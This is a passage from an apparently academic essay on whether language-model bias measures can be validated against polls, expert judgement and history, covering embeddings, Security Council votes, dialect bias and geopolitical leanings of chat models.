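There is less evidence for ethnic groups. The embeddings' associations between occupations and Hispanic or Asian surnames matched those groups' shares of the occupations, though the Asian result was much less certain. The researchers had no survey of attitudes toward ethnic groups, so they compared the embeddings with historical events. In 1910, the adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel", and by 1990 they included "passive" and "inhibited". The overall pattern of these adjectives changed in the 1960s, when a new law increased Asian immigration,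 and again in the 1980s. The adjectives associated with Russian surnames changed sharply in the 1950s, at the start of the Cold War. In the *New York Times*, words about Islam moved closer to words about terrorism after the attacks of 1993 and 2001.

These explanations are post hoc, like those for LABDet. Garg and colleagues offer a comparison, since associations with Hispanic surnames changed gradually and no single event dominates the history of Hispanic immigration. But they also interpreted that case after seeing the result. The link between Islam and terrorism may reflect reporting on attacks rather than hostility toward Muslims. The study leaves out Black Americans because their surnames overlap too much with those of White Americans for the method to distinguish the two groups.

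### Antisemitism and anti-communism in the German parliament

Walter, Kirschner and colleagues (2021), in *Diachronic Analysis of German Parliamentary Proceedings*, analysed debates from 1867 to 2020, covering the German Empire, the Weimar Republic, the Nazi period and the Federal Republic (only West Germany until 1990). They had a clearer prediction to test, because historians would expect antisemitism to rise toward the Nazi period and fall after 1945.

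The researchers used the word-association test of Caliskan and colleagues to compare a list of Christian words and a list of Jewish words with seven pairs of positive and negative words, covering subjects such as patriotism, greed and conspiracy. The average score rose from the early Empire to a peak in the Weimar Republic, then mostly fell after 1949, ending below its starting point. A second embedding measure gave a similar trend, and a third, based on which words occur near each other, gave weaker results in the same direction.

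This broadly fits the history, but the embeddings don't cover the most important period. The Nazis largely abolished parliamentary debate, so the researchers had only 230,000 words from 1933 to 1942, compared with 36 million from the Weimar Republic, and left those years out. The Weimar peak is therefore the highest only among the periods measured, and we can't tell from the study whether the measure would have detected the worst antisemitism in German history.

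One of the seven comparisons, which used general positive and negative words such as "love" and "murder", also departed from the expected trend. Its score stayed about as high after 1949 as before. Walter and colleagues explain that the postwar parliament often discussed the Holocaust and Germany's responsibility for it, so words related to Jews appeared near words about death. This is very plausible, and it means the comparison doesn't measure antisemitism in the later period. The list of words related to Jews also includes "Israel" and "Israelis", so debates about wars in the Middle East could have had the same effect.

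The measures did worse on anti-communism, which is a harder test. As a historian would predict, the word-association score was high in the early Empire, which had laws against socialists, and peaked between 1949 and 1969, at the height of the Cold War. The second measure instead rose until 1982, dipped, and rose again until 2020, long after the collapse of the Soviet Union. Walter and colleagues suggest that the late rise reflects the main parties' opposition to populist and anti-democratic forces. But the populist party that grew most in those years, the Alternative for Germany, is on the far right, so hostility toward it does not easily explain a rise in measured anti-communism.

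The researchers admit that the anti-communism results are "not entirely conclusive", but add that all the peaks make intuitive sense. The word lists may be a simpler explanation. The lists change in 1949 to keep up with the language, so part of the change in scores across that year may come from the new words. The additions to the communist list include "Diktatur" (dictatorship), which was already one of the negative words in the comparison for propaganda. A word's cosine similarity with itself is 1, so this overlap raises the word-association score regardless of what was said in parliament.

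The membership of parliament also changed. Communists sat there in the Weimar Republic and the early Federal Republic, and the Nazi party was banned after 1945. A falling score could mean that politicians became less hostile or that the most hostile ones had gone, and neither change necessarily reflects public opinion.

### What polls can settle

A good poll is far more reliable than a panel of five experts. Wang randomly split the European Social Survey's respondents into two halves, and the country averages from the halves had a median correlation of 0.98. Pollsters can also draw samples that represent a whole population. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares language models with public opinion on religion in 12 Asian countries and territories, relies on Pew surveys that selected locations and households systematically and corrected for people who didn't respond.

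Polls can contradict a bias measure in ways that are hard to explain away. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared nine model set-ups with five polls from the 2024 US election. All nine overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability, by 10 to 40%. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) found that Llama 3 associated anger, disgust, fear and sadness more with Democrats, whereas human participants associated them more with Republicans.

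The main weakness of polls is their coverage. In the World Values Survey, one of the largest international surveys, people are asked whom they would not want as neighbours. The options, reproduced in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), include "people of a different race" and "immigrants/foreign workers" but no particular nationality, so the answers can't be used to test whether a Turkish model should rank Syrians below Moroccans. The nationality poll that Tanaka and colleagues used does name countries, but its respondents represent only two of LABDet's six languages, English and French. Sometimes researchers have to collect the data themselves. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) describes a survey conducted because the standard ones on stereotypes left out lesbians, bisexuals and nonbinary people.

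Polls also cover time unevenly. According to *Debiasing International Attitudes* (2025), Pew has annual figures on American views of China from 2005, and Gallup has irregular ones from 1979. Most other pairs of countries probably have less data, because China is a major power of great interest to Americans. It is also unclear which year's poll to compare with a model trained on text from many decades. If opinion has changed a lot, researchers who don't choose a year in advance could pick the one that best fits the model's bias scores.

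People may also hide their prejudices. According to research cited in *Multi-region investigation of 'man' as default in attitudes*, asking people directly is the best way to measure racial attitudes they hold openly. For attitudes people would rather not admit, *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that implicit tests, which don't ask for an opinion, are probably less affected by the wish to give an acceptable answer. The two kinds of test can give quite different results for the same people. In the Dutch study, the correlation between participants' Implicit Association Test scores and their ratings of the two varieties was only 0.19. A bias measure could therefore agree with the results of one kind of test but not the other.

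### Where experts add something

Experts are most useful where polls don't exist. To judge attitudes before the 1930s, historians can draw on laws, letters, newspapers and election campaigns, and they know how far to trust each. Expert-coded datasets also cover this period, but they mostly measure groups' power or treatment rather than attitudes toward them. Experts may also be the only practical source on small groups that national polls don't cover, though their judgements about these groups will be less certain.

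Political scientists can also say which recorded number to use, a choice that affected the result or its meaning in most of these studies. Someone who studies public opinion would notice that a poll measured views of Russia rather than of Russians. A specialist on postwar Germany would expect words for Jews to appear near words for death in speeches of remembrance, and could have dropped that comparison before anyone calculated a score. For occupations, an expert on stereotypes would ask whether the measure is meant to match beliefs about women's jobs or census data, since Garg and colleagues found that the two give different answers.

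## What does agreement with real attitudes prove about a bias measure?

Agreement shows that a bias score is related to real attitudes, but not why. Scores might match an opinion poll because the model absorbed the public's prejudices, because unpopular groups tend to appear in bad news, or because those groups' names are rare. Even if the match does come from prejudice, some researchers would call the model biased and others would call it accurate.

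### Four things a score could track

| What a low score for Syrians might reflect | Example | Evidence to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Public attitudes | Many people wouldn't want a Syrian neighbour | An opinion poll |
| The tone of the training text | Newspapers write about Syrians with contempt, whatever most people think | Ratings of sentences that mention Syrians |
| Bad events near the group's name | Newspapers report bombings in Syria | Counts of violent news about each group |
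| The model's treatment of people | The model ranks Syrian flat-hunters lower | An experiment with matched applications |

These are hard to separate because they often occur together. Hostile newspapers can make the public more hostile, and a war produces both refugees and bad news. For example, LABDet's correlation with BERT's training text suggests that its scores follow the tone of the text, but that tone may come from reports of wars.

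Suppose a model's only source on Syrians was sympathetic war reporting, with sentences like "Shelling killed twelve Syrians" and "Syrian families fled the city". The writers don't dislike Syrians, but a sentiment classifier would probably still give "Syrian" a low score. Something similar may have happened in an embedding trained on Google News. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* reports that the word closest to "black_male" was "assaulted". Crime reports often use the phrase "black male", and the embedding doesn't show whether the men were suspects or victims.

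Researchers can distinguish war reporting from hostility by rating how a text portrays Syrians separately from how pleasant the text is. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that makes this distinction. One of its sentences, about someone who "was a pimp and her friend was happy", is labelled positive for sentiment but negative for "regard", the way it portrays the person. A sentence about a Syrian surgeon who died saving patients would be negative for sentiment but positive for regard. A researcher could have a model write several hundred texts about Syrians and as many about Danes, blank out the nationalities, and ask people to rate each text for sentiment and regard. If war reporting explains the low score, the Syrian texts should be sadder than the Danish ones but no more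 contemptuous.

A comparison across many groups can also help. The researcher counts how often each group appears in violent news, then calculates how closely the score and the poll agree once the influence of that news is removed. This is a partial correlation:

*r*(score, poll, without news) = (*r*ₛₚ − *r*ₛₙ*r*ₚₙ) / √((1 − *r*ₛₙ²)(1 − *r*ₚₙ²))

where s is the score, p the poll and n the amount of violent news. Suppose the score and the poll correlate at 0.6. If violent news correlates at −0.8 with the score and −0.7 with the poll, the partial correlation is only 0.09, so news could explain nearly all the agreement. If both of those correlations are −0.4, it is 0.52, and most of the agreement remains. A low result is a warning rather than proof that the measure is wrong. If violent news made the public hostile in the first place, removing its influence removes some real hostility too.

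### Two meanings of bias

In their 2026 study of the UN Security Council, Choi and colleagues distinguish two meanings of bias. A model can depart from reality or from an ideal, usually equal treatment. Their example is a model that predicts less education for people from developing countries than for people from developed countries. If official statistics support the prediction, the model matches reality but still departs from equal treatment.

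The choice changes what agreement with a prejudiced public means. Suppose the public's feeling about Syrians in a poll is −0.4, on a scale where 0 is its feeling about people in general. In the last column of the table, public attitudes are the reality that a model should reproduce, so it should also score Syrians at −0.4.

| | Score for Syrians | Departure from equal treatment | Departure from public attitudes |
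|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |

If bias means unequal treatment, Model A's agreement with the poll gives the measure some support, because a model trained on a prejudiced society's text will probably pick up the prejudice, and the measure has apparently detected it. If bias instead means departure from public attitudes, a model is unbiased by definition when it agrees with the poll, so that agreement can't also be evidence that the measure works. A broken measure that returned the poll's numbers for every model would rate every model as unbiased.

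"Reality" is also ambiguous, because it can mean what the public believes about a group or what is true of that group. The public may be quite wrong about Syrians, so a model that describes them as dangerous could match public attitudes and still badly misstate the crime figures. Researchers who define bias as departure from reality therefore have to say which of these they mean.

### Votes in the Security Council as the reference

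States behave differently from one another, and Choi and colleagues see less of a moral duty to treat states alike than to treat people alike, so they measured bias as departure from reality. They studied the Security Council's five permanent members, using 722 official records that each combine a resolution's text, the votes and the meeting transcript. They tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small and Qwen3 30B, which are all fairly small and now old.

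In two of the five tests, the models judged the countries directly. They picked the more "uncooperative" or "irresponsible" of two countries for each of the Council's eight functions, and they ranked all five countries on seven topics, such as terrorism and human rights. The researchers compared these judgements with a reference ranking based on votes.

In another test, the models voted as each country's representative on 66 drafts that the Council had not adopted. A country's score rises by 1 if the model votes yes where the country voted no, and falls by 1 in the reverse case. Errors involving an abstention count for half. The researchers also told the models, falsely, that one country's veto had blocked a resolution, and asked which country it was. Finally, they checked whether the models' neutral headlines resembled headlines that made a country look supportive or obstructive.

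The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four models, except for headlines.

| Country | Functions on which models judged it more harshly than the reference (of 8) | Topics on which models ranked it below the reference (of 7) | Simulated votes compared with real ones | Share of false vetoes blamed on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6 | 6 to 7 | −30 to +9.2 | 2% to 18% |
| Russia | 3 | 1 to 3 | −30 to +1.8 | 37% to 89% |
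| France | 0 to 4 | 1 to 6 | +13.5 to +19 | 1% to 2% |
| Britain | 0 to 1 | 0 | +13.2 to +21.3 | Under 1% |
| United States | 0 to 1 | 0 | +16 to +24.5 | 3% to 60% |

Compared with the references, the models generally tilted against China and Russia and toward the three Western countries. In all four models, the headlines leaned slightly against Russia and toward France. But GPT-4o mini attributed 60% of the false vetoes to the United States, and the other three models overstated China's support for drafts.

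The main objection is that a voting record is itself a contestable baseline. To turn votes into a ranking, the researchers had to decide how much each vote should count:

- a yes adds *w* × 0.5 × (1 − *s*)
- an abstention adds nothing
- a no subtracts *w* × *s*

Here *w* is the draft's relevance to the topic and *s* is the share of drafts on that topic that the country helped to propose. A small minimum keeps the factors *s* and 1 − *s* above zero. The researchers reason that a yes to one's own proposal is partly self-interested, and that a no means more from a country that is active on the topic. With *w* = 1, a no lowers the score by 0.1 for a country that helped to propose 10% of the drafts and by 0.6 for one that helped to propose 60%. A country that rarely proposes drafts therefore loses little by voting no.

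In the resulting reference, China ranks first on human rights and the United States last. China is first on six of the seven topics, so on those six a model can only match the reference or rank China lower. The United States is fourth or fifth on all seven, so a model has little room to rank it lower. Some of the apparent bias on this test may simply come from these extreme positions.

Votes also have political meanings that a formula misses. A state may vote against a draft because it is too weak, or because a rival proposed it to provoke a veto. A state's vote on human rights abroad is also weak evidence of its own human rights record. Choi and colleagues left out expert ratings because experts can disagree greatly about countries, but their formula contains judgements too, and a UN specialist would probably have questioned the human rights ranking. They also used a language model to assign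 topics to each draft, so the reference isn't fully independent of the kind of system being tested.

The researchers count any blame for the false vetoes as bias, because no permanent member voted against these resolutions. But the question forces a model to guess. Russia, counting the Soviet Union, has cast more vetoes than any other member, so a well-informed diplomat would often guess Russia too.

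The simulated votes are the best evidence because they can be compared with how each country voted. Part of the tilt may be a general tendency to vote yes, since the models also overstated the support of most of the ten elected members. But that tendency doesn't easily explain why all three Western countries scored well above China and Russia in every model.

### Agreement that comes from an artefact

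Word frequency can make a bias score correlate with real attitudes even if the score doesn't measure them. For *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained a general embedding model, then trained it further on 500,000 tweets from each area. For each area, they ran Caliskan and colleagues' word-association test, comparing African-American and European-American names, and correlated the results with five regional measures of racial attitudes or segregation.

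| Regional measure | Correlation with anti-Black embedding score | Remaining association after controlling for name frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Openly stated preference for White people | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 |

All five correlations are statistically significant, but three have the wrong sign, meaning that resentment or segregation was higher where the embeddings looked less biased. If van Loon and colleagues had collected only the first two measures, their results would have appeared to validate the test.

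Embeddings tend to place rare words near negative ones, probably because people use positive words more often. Black names are rarer on Twitter in areas where fewer Black people live, so the test found more "bias" there. Standard controls for poverty, education and population did not remove the five associations, but none was significant once the researchers controlled for the share of names that were distinctively Black. The evidence for this explanation is weakest for segregation, where the association only fell from −0.19 to −0.12, and 214 areas are too few to rule out a small real effect.

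Researchers can guard against this by controlling for frequency or by choosing names that are about equally common. *A historical evaluation of the disease avoidance theory of xenophobia* did the latter when it compared how closely native and non-native group names were associated with words of disgust.

Template sentences can distort scores as well. Kohankhaki and colleagues tested how models classify the sentiment of sentences such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics", swapping in six racial and ethnic groups. They trained ten models for the task and prompted six without further training. Many of the models mistook neutral or positive sentences about White people for negative ones more often than the average for all groups. They also tended to label sentences about White people positive less often.

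The researchers doubt that this is real hostility. American writers often mention a person's race when the person isn't White and omit it when the person is White, a pattern linguists call markedness. "A White cartoonist" is therefore an unusual phrase, and models may be reacting to that. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because testing it properly would require training a large model on text that mentions everyone's race equally often.

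The same tests often gave poor results for African Americans, which would have looked like ordinary prejudice if the researchers had tested only that group. The result for White people exposed the problem because it disagreed with expected attitudes. Nationality scores could have a similar flaw, since a Turkish newspaper has little reason to call a Turkish shopkeeper Turkish. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest comparing "a CEO" with "a White CEO", or using a neutral placeholder. LABDet makes this kind of comparison with its blank token, but that doesn't entirely solve the problem, because a sentence without a nationality isn't about any one group.

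Templates may also make a bias look stronger than it would in ordinary text. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) gives the example of a small classifier that uses a model's internal states to tell "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor". It scores 1.0 on these templates, where guessing would score 0.5. Its score falls to 0.70 on realistic text, in which about 70% of sentences mention no demographic group, and to 0.55 on a small sample with fewer clues.

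### Does a score predict how a model behaves?

Association scores are often a poor guide to how a model will treat people. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames. Each model had to divide 100 points among types of school and university that a person with a given surname might have attended. Elite surnames received 6 to 62 more points for high-status institutions than common surnames did. In all eight models, they also received more of these points than surnames that were merely rare, so rarity doesn't explain the association.

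Abdullah X then gave the models invented candidates for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid, changing only the surname. In five models, the difference in decisions between elite and common surnames was reliably smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, and the other three results were small or imprecise. Gemini had the strongest association, at 62 points, but the surname made almost no difference to its decisions.

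Across the eight models, associations and decisions correlated at 0.20, with a 95% interval of about −0.59 to 0.79 using Fisher's transformation. With so few models, individual cases such as Gemini are better evidence than the correlation. The candidates also had clear qualifications, and a surname might affect a model's decision more when the model has little other information.

Researchers have argued about this link for years. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) raised and lowered the bias in word embeddings and checked whether programs built on them became more or less biased too. The programs matched pronouns to people or detected hate speech in English or Spanish, and the researchers found no relationship that held across the experiments. One Spanish test, which is close to a test of nationality bias, measured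 how pleasant the associations of typical migrant names were and how well a program detected hate speech against migrants. Overall, the two were not positively correlated.

Some of the failures may have come from comparing tests that didn't match. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a model's internal gender bias tracked its bias in use when both measurements came from the same dataset, but the relationship disappeared when the internal measurement came from a different one (*r*² = 0.025). *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues with matching word lists, and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns but still little or none for hate speech.

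*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) used one score throughout. For gender, it was the difference in how often a model chose an occupation when the pronoun was "he" and when it was "she". In four models, scores based on word probabilities correlated at 0.94 or more with scores based on answers to prompts. On a different dataset, the correlations for nationality were as low as 0.42. The two versions of the gender test used the same sentences, so the high correlation shows that bias persists when the format changes, but not that it carries over to a new task.

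Results from realistic tasks are less encouraging. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three standard tests of gender bias with bias in bedtime stories, descriptions of users and exercises for people learning English. Among seven models, the least biased model on the standard tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen model to be the least biased on the realistic tasks.

An association that doesn't show in a model's output could still affect its later decisions. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, compared three models' internal states for sentences by experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and by novices, and used the difference to find a direction that represents expertise. When users mentioned their race or gender, the models' internal states often shifted along this direction, while the reading level of the answers hardly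 changed. Pushing one small model's internal states toward expertise raised the share of job candidates it would hire from 50% to 75%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 25%. This shows that the direction can affect decisions, but the shifts caused by race or gender may be too small to do so.

*Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) offers a framework for reconciling conflicts between bias tests. It sorts the tests into three levels: associations, decisions in artificial tasks, and realistic output such as a cover letter. A model may pair "surgeon" with "John" but rate men's and women's CVs equally. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different levels. Researchers should choose the test that most resembles the use in question, and treat a conflict as a clue about when bias appears.

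Morehouse and colleagues also make predictions, so their framework need not become another way to explain any result after the fact. They expect tests to correlate better within a level than between levels, and association tests to follow real-world statistics most closely. The studies above fit the first prediction fairly well. Abdullah X compared associations with decisions and found almost no link. Sivakumar and colleagues found a very strong link for gender, using a dataset that Morehouse and colleagues class as an association test whatever its format.

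Morehouse and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Charlesworth and colleagues in which word-association scores were related to people's implicit but not explicit attitudes. If that holds generally, an ordinary opinion poll may be the wrong criterion for a score based on embeddings.

### What a match or a mismatch allows us to conclude

Agreement with real attitudes supports a bias measure only to the extent that other factors would not have produced the same agreement. A correlation with a poll is much stronger evidence if it remains after controlling for name frequency and violent news, and also appears in natural sentences. Even then, it supports only a claim about what the model associates with Syrians. To claim that the model would treat Syrian flat-hunters unfairly, a researcher has to test it on rental applications.

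A mismatch has at least three possible causes: the measure may be faulty, the criterion may be wrong, or the model may not mirror society. For a base model, ratings of the training text can help tell these apart.

| Does the score match the training text? | Does it match the poll? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model learned from text that resembles public opinion, or the same events affected both |
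| Yes | No | The text doesn't represent the public, or the poll asked about something else |
| No | Yes | The ratings of the text are faulty, or the match is a coincidence |
| No | No | The measure is probably at fault |

LABDet's English score for Turks is much lower than the training text would predict, so the measure is the first thing to check. Köksal and colleagues had no ratings of the German training text, so the high German score for Turks can't be compared with it.

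## Does the check work for chat models?

The check works less well for chat models than for base models. A base model has learned from what people wrote, so historical attitudes are a reasonable first guess at its biases. Post-training can change how a model describes a country or a minority while public opinion stays the same. It can also make a model's direct answers more favourable without removing its less obvious associations. A single chat model also answers people in dozens of languages, so it is unclear whose attitudes its scores should match.

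### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent tested where geopolitical bias comes from by comparing base models with the chat models that developers made from them. The seven pairs were Llama 3 and Gemma 4 from the United States, Mistral 7B from France, and Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4 from China. Each model read short accounts of incidents between two countries and chose which country had acted more justifiably.

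The researchers wrote 79 scenarios, from border skirmishes to espionage, and ran them with 28 pairs of countries in English, French and Chinese. Each type of scenario had versions with the aggressor and defender reversed. For the main results, they kept the 31 scenarios in which models usually named the other country when asked who had acted *less* justifiably.

The score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model picks a given country. Zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in the country's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The table gives the scores for China in English.

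| Model | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3, Gemma 4 and Mistral 7B | −0.73 to −0.15 | −2.77 to −0.96 | −2.04 to −0.72 |

Six of the seven base models were near neutral. The exception was GLM 4, and Bladon and Bent suspect that its "base" version had already received some post-training. After post-training, six of the seven families had shifted toward China if their developer was Chinese and away from it if their developer was Western. Qwen changed most, from almost neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in favor of China.

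Qwen favoured China most strongly against Japan (+4.39) and the United States (+4.34), and least against Indonesia (+0.78), an order that a historian could easily explain. Among countries that Bladon and Bent had made up, Qwen ranked "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, highest and "Bretherland", which sounds English, lowest, whereas Mistral ranked Bretherland highest. These countries have no history, so the models must have been reacting to the sound of the names.

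The claim about developers is less secure than the Qwen result. If each shift were a coin toss, at least six of seven would go the same way with probability 2 × (7 + 1)/2⁷ = 0.125. A test that also uses the sizes of the shifts gives stronger evidence (*p* = 0.032). However, "the developer's side" only means for or against China. The French-made Mistral chat model scored France at −1.46 in English and favoured it (+0.45) only when prompted in French.

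The multiple-choice format may also miss biases in base models. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score is weak evidence of its preferences. The other base models did choose between the answers, but a base model that doesn't properly follow the question could look neutral whatever it had learned about China. Bladon and Bent accept that they can't rule out hidden biases.

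When asked for a short explanation first, Qwen mostly chose whichever country was listed second, so its final choices hardly favoured China on average. A preference for China remained in the probabilities, but it fell from +2.91 to +0.84. The +2.91 therefore doesn't mean that Qwen would side with China 18 times out of 19 in conversation. All seven models are also much smaller than the leading chat models, which may behave differently.

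### Training text or post-training?

These results seem to conflict with the studies of OLMo and Pythia, in which base models picked up stereotypes from their training text, but both findings could be right because the tests measure different things. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of stereotyped and opposite statements, whereas Bladon and Bent asked for a verdict. A base model could associate China with words from hostile news reports without consistently blaming China for an airspace incident. Post-training teaches a model to give verdicts and might turn an existing association into a preference.

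Developers could also add preferences during post-training, either deliberately or by accident while training a model to be helpful and avoid offence. Bladon and Bent can't distinguish these possibilities, because developers don't publish enough about their methods.

There is also direct evidence that training text can change a model's view of a government. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a study from the same year that found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training collections. When the researchers trained models further on this material, the models became more favourable to the Chinese government. The study does not show how much of this effect reaches released chat models. A researcher could learn more by running both an association test and a forced-choice test on each published intermediate version of a model such as OLMo.

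### Do models favour their home countries?

Most of the evidence suggests that political scientists could not adjust their expectations well by checking where each chat model's developer is based. This would work if models reliably favoured their developers' side.

In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral to rate leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rated Xi Jinping and China higher than the Western models did. But it consistently rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi, and its highest-rated places were Taiwan and Japan, although China's foreign relations would suggest ratings near the bottom for both. Mistral, a French model, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

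DeepSeek favours China more than other models do, but it doesn't favour China over other countries. Chang and colleagues collected the ratings in March 2025, so the ratings describe models that are now old.

Newer studies also find that a developer's country predicts little about a model's geopolitical leanings. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how often 24 models refuse requests that would shift power from one country to another, and finds the same direction of geopolitical bias in American and Chinese models. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), models took positions on United Nations resolutions without being told how any country had voted. Among the Security Council's five permanent members, the United States had the positions furthest from those of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and France had the positions closest to DeepSeek's.

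Yet American models can still prefer policies that the United States supports. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate economic and security policies, each randomly described as supported by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated the same policies much lower when China or Russia supported them. DeepSeek mostly did not, but it also rated them much lower when asked to justify its ratings. The Security Council study found a similar tilt against China and Russia, including in Alibaba's Qwen3.

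These results don't necessarily contradict the UN study. The United States often votes against resolutions that most states support, so a model can agree with the resolutions and still trust a policy more when the United States endorses it. A political scientist would have to know whether a test measures agreement with the resolutions or trust in US endorsements before predicting the result.

### Direct answers and hidden associations

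A chat model can give favourable answers about a group and still judge its members harshly when the prompt doesn't name the group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed this with African American English in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They gave models tweets in this dialect, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", and tweets in standard American English. The models assigned probabilities to adjectives describing the writer. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models about African Americans by name.

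The adjectives came from a series of studies, starting in 1933, in which Americans chose the words that best described various ethnic groups. The adjectives the models associated with the dialect most resembled the stereotypes from 1933 and hardly resembled those from 2012. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five most strongly associated adjectives included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five in 1933. When the researchers named African Americans, the models' descriptions were much more positive. These were closest to the 2012 results, but rarely matched them better than chance.

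Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They rated the strongest adjectives from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive).

| What the model judged | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, by name | +0.22 | +1.05 |
| Writers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. The pattern is what one would expect if human raters penalise open racism but don't notice prejudice against a dialect, though the two models may differ in other ways too. Post-training might even reinforce that prejudice. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which stand in for human raters during post-training, often score text in African American English lower than other text.

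The resemblance to 1933 doesn't prove that the models learned attitudes from the 1930s. The models judged a dialect, whereas people in the old studies judged a named group at a time when Americans expressed racism more openly. Americans today might judge the same tweets just as harshly, so their ratings would be a better criterion than the historical surveys.

The dialect also affected decisions in artificial trials where a short text was the only evidence. The models convicted writers of African American English in 68.7% of cases and writers of standard English in 62.1%. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for writers of African American English and 22.8% for writers of standard English. Real courts don't decide cases this way, but the experiment shows that the associations can influence the models' verdicts.

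Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar split using the prompted version of the word-association test. They tested eight chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The score is

bias = share of group A's words that fit its stereotype + share of group B's words that fit its stereotype − 1

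In one example, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it assigned to "girl" were in the humanities or arts, and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were sciences, so the bias score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43. In another example, GPT-4 paired all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black", which gives the maximum score of 1.

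Bai and colleagues found biased associations across the models for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. Yet GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on standard tests. On 98% of ambiguous questions from BBQ, it correctly answered that there was not enough information.

Some of the association scores may overstate prejudice. "Black" and "white" are also colours, and "black" has negative meanings unrelated to race. The bias was smaller when the researchers used African and European names.

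GPT-4's word associations also predicted its choices between two people, such as which one should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. The odds of a discriminatory choice were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point rise in the association score. However, GPT-4 completed both tasks in the same prompt, so its word pairings could have influenced its decisions. Bai and colleagues also designed the decisions to mirror the word test. When GPT-4 judged one person at a time, it discriminated less.

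The gap between direct and indirect tests persists in some newer models but not all. In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), all eight open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) showed more bias when a question only hinted at a group than when it named the group. Three closed models showed almost no bias on either kind of question. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting a model reason before it answers reduces some hidden biases.

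This is a problem for validation by expert judgement, because expert knowledge could support either result unless the researcher decides beforehand which kind of attitude the measure should capture. GPT-3.5's direct answers would seem plausible to a political scientist who knows that Americans now express less racism in surveys, and its judgements of the dialect would seem equally plausible to one who studies discrimination in hiring or the courts.

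### Countries with nothing to fight about

Researchers can avoid explaining every score afterwards by including countries for which nobody expects a bias. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) did this in *Poli-Bias*, which tested seven open-weight chat models from the United States, Europe and China. With help from researchers in international law, they wrote 61 scenarios about war crimes and other violations. The two prompts in each pair differ only in which country is the aggressor and which is the victim. The model might have to classify the crime, rate its severity, or defend one of the two countries.

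The study uses 32 country pairs in four equal groups: countries in active conflict (such as Russia and Ukraine), countries with serious tensions (China and the United States), countries without a recent conflict (France and Germany), and invented countries. The last two groups serve as controls. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two answers in each pair and scored how unevenly they treated the countries, from 0 to 15.

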